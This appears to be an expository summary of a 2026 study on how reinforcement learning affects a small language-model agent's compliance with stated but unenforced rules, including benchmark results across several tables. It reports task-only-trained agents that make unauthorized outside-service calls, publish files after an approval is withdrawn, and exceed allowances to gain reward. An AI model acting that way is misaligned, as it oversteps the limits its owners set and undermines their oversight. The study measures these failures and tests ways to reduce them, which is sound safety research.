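InterruptBench and AdaPlanBench test models after training. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studies how reinforcement learning affects an agent's compliance with rules it can read. Shen trains Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion parameters, using GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others.

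In both main training tasks, the agent's resources are limited. In one, it completes computing jobs on its own machine or through an outside service, which it is allowed to call only a certain number of times. In the other, it divides resources among several periods and must stay within a total allowance. The instructions state the limits, but the software does not enforce them.

Shen built the tasks so that an agent can always finish the required work within the rules but can earn more reward by breaking them. The extra reward is often for real work, such as the additional jobs an agent completes by making unauthorized calls.

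The two kinds of training differ in one term. Let $I$ be 1 if the agent broke any rule during the episode, and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Task-only training: } R_{\text{task}} \qquad\qquad \text{Safety training: } R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I, \quad \lambda = 1$$

The penalty makes compliance the best strategy if $\lambda$ is larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking the rules. In one billing task, the best compliant run scores 0.87, and a run with unauthorized calls and an outdated report scores 0.91, so a penalty of 1 outweighs the gain of 0.04. Unlike Lagrangian training, this method keeps $\lambda$ fixed.

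The table shows results for calls to the outside service on 24 new tasks, with two attempts at each. Here the permission stays the same throughout each episode.

| Measure | Before training | Task-only training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
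| Work done under a looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Task-only training made the agent more productive but much less compliant, even though it could read the limit. In the last row, the safety-trained agent used the extra calls when it had permission, so simply avoiding the outside service does not explain why it broke few rules.

#### An approval that changes the rules

Shen then tested agents trained on these resource limits in tasks where the rules change during the episode. The agent prepares a file for release, has it checked, obtains approval and publishes it. In one example, the owner replaces version 2 of the checking rule with version 3 after the file has passed, and withdraws the first approval. The file is still correct, but the check report and the approval no longer apply. The agent trained only on the task published anyway. The safety-trained agent ran the new check and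 obtained a second approval before publishing.

In the hardest version, the constraint begins when the agent receives a reply to its request for approval. The reply seems to give permission to proceed, but it creates new duties by changing the evidence that the owner requires and the conditions for publishing. The file does not change, and the agent receives the new requirements in text, so this is an announced change in the constraint.

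In LTL terms, the owner has replaced the formula partway through and specified that the work on the file still counts as progress but the earlier evidence does not. Unlike a moving robot, the agent can wait. As long as it has not published, it can renew the evidence first, so it can normally avoid a violation.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent finished without breaking a rule at any point.

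| What changes during the task | Attempts per agent | Before training | Task-only training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rule and approval conditions | 64 | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, plus permission to use an outside vendor | 64 | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Approval response changes the rules | 48 | Not given | 27.1% | 62.5% |

In the approval test, safety training raised the number of safe completions from 13 to 30 out of 48. Both agents did almost all of the useful work (0.992 and 0.998), so the safety-trained agent did not become safer by doing less of it.

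#### How strong the evidence is

The 48 attempts consist of two attempts at each of only 24 versions of the task. Even if both attempts at a version always had the same outcome, the difference of 35 percentage points would be about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the vendor test, the difference between 36 and 29 safe completions could be due to chance, because it is little more than one standard error even if all the attempts are independent.

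These calculations concern only the tasks. Each comparison uses one agent of each type, and a second training run might produce an agent that behaves differently. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

The approval test also lacks a figure for the untrained model, so the improvement from 27.1% to 62.5% could mean that safety training taught the agent to handle new duties, that task-only training made it worse at this, or both. In the first row of the table, the agent with task-only training had 23 fewer safe completions than the safety-trained agent and nine fewer than the untrained model, which suggests both.

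In the first two tests, Shen also ran the same tasks with looser rules that left the earlier evidence and approval valid. Under these rules, both trained agents were safe in every attempt. Their failures under the stricter rules therefore came from the changing requirements, not the difficulty of the tasks.

Some of the violations look more like oversights than attempts to gain reward. In the approval test, the agent with task-only training broke a rule in 35 attempts, but only 15 of these earned demonstrably more than any compliant attempt could have. After safety training, the figures were 18 and 10. An agent that breaks a rule in 18 of 48 attempts is still unreliable. For this particular failure, a simple filter that compares the version of the report with the version of the rule before each publication might do better. Shen's environments leave out such checks on purpose, so that the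 agent's own behavior determines the result.

#### Transfer to other tasks

The agents had trained on resource limits, not on the release tasks, so the improvement transferred to a different kind of rule. Shen also adapted the changing-evidence tests to warehouse, finance, manufacturing and public-service settings. Safety training raised safe completions in all four by 12.5 to 50 percentage points compared with task-only training. These versions differ only in their descriptions and tool names, so the results show that the agent can cope with new wording, but not that it can cope with four new kinds of change.

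Transfer in another direction was weaker. Shen trained agents on repairing and checking files, then tested them on dividing resources. On new tasks, the safety-trained agent broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, while the agent trained only to complete tasks broke one in 46. The untrained model also broke a rule in 39, so safety training did not make the agent more compliant than it was before training.

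The order of training matters too. When Shen added the penalty after a period of task-only training, it removed only a small part of the agent's learned habit of breaking rules. The agent still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts at the tasks with outside calls, compared with 44 when task-only training continued.

The penalty also gives an agent no incentive to avoid repeated violations. Because $I$ cannot exceed 1, an agent that has already published without valid approval receives no further penalty for doing so again in the same episode. Penalizing every violation would encourage the agent to return to compliance, which matters most when a rule changes too late for the agent to comply from the start.

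Shen expects stronger models to start out safer and to handle simple rules more reliably. No one has tested whether task-only training would change their compliance more or less than it changed a 4-billion-parameter model's.
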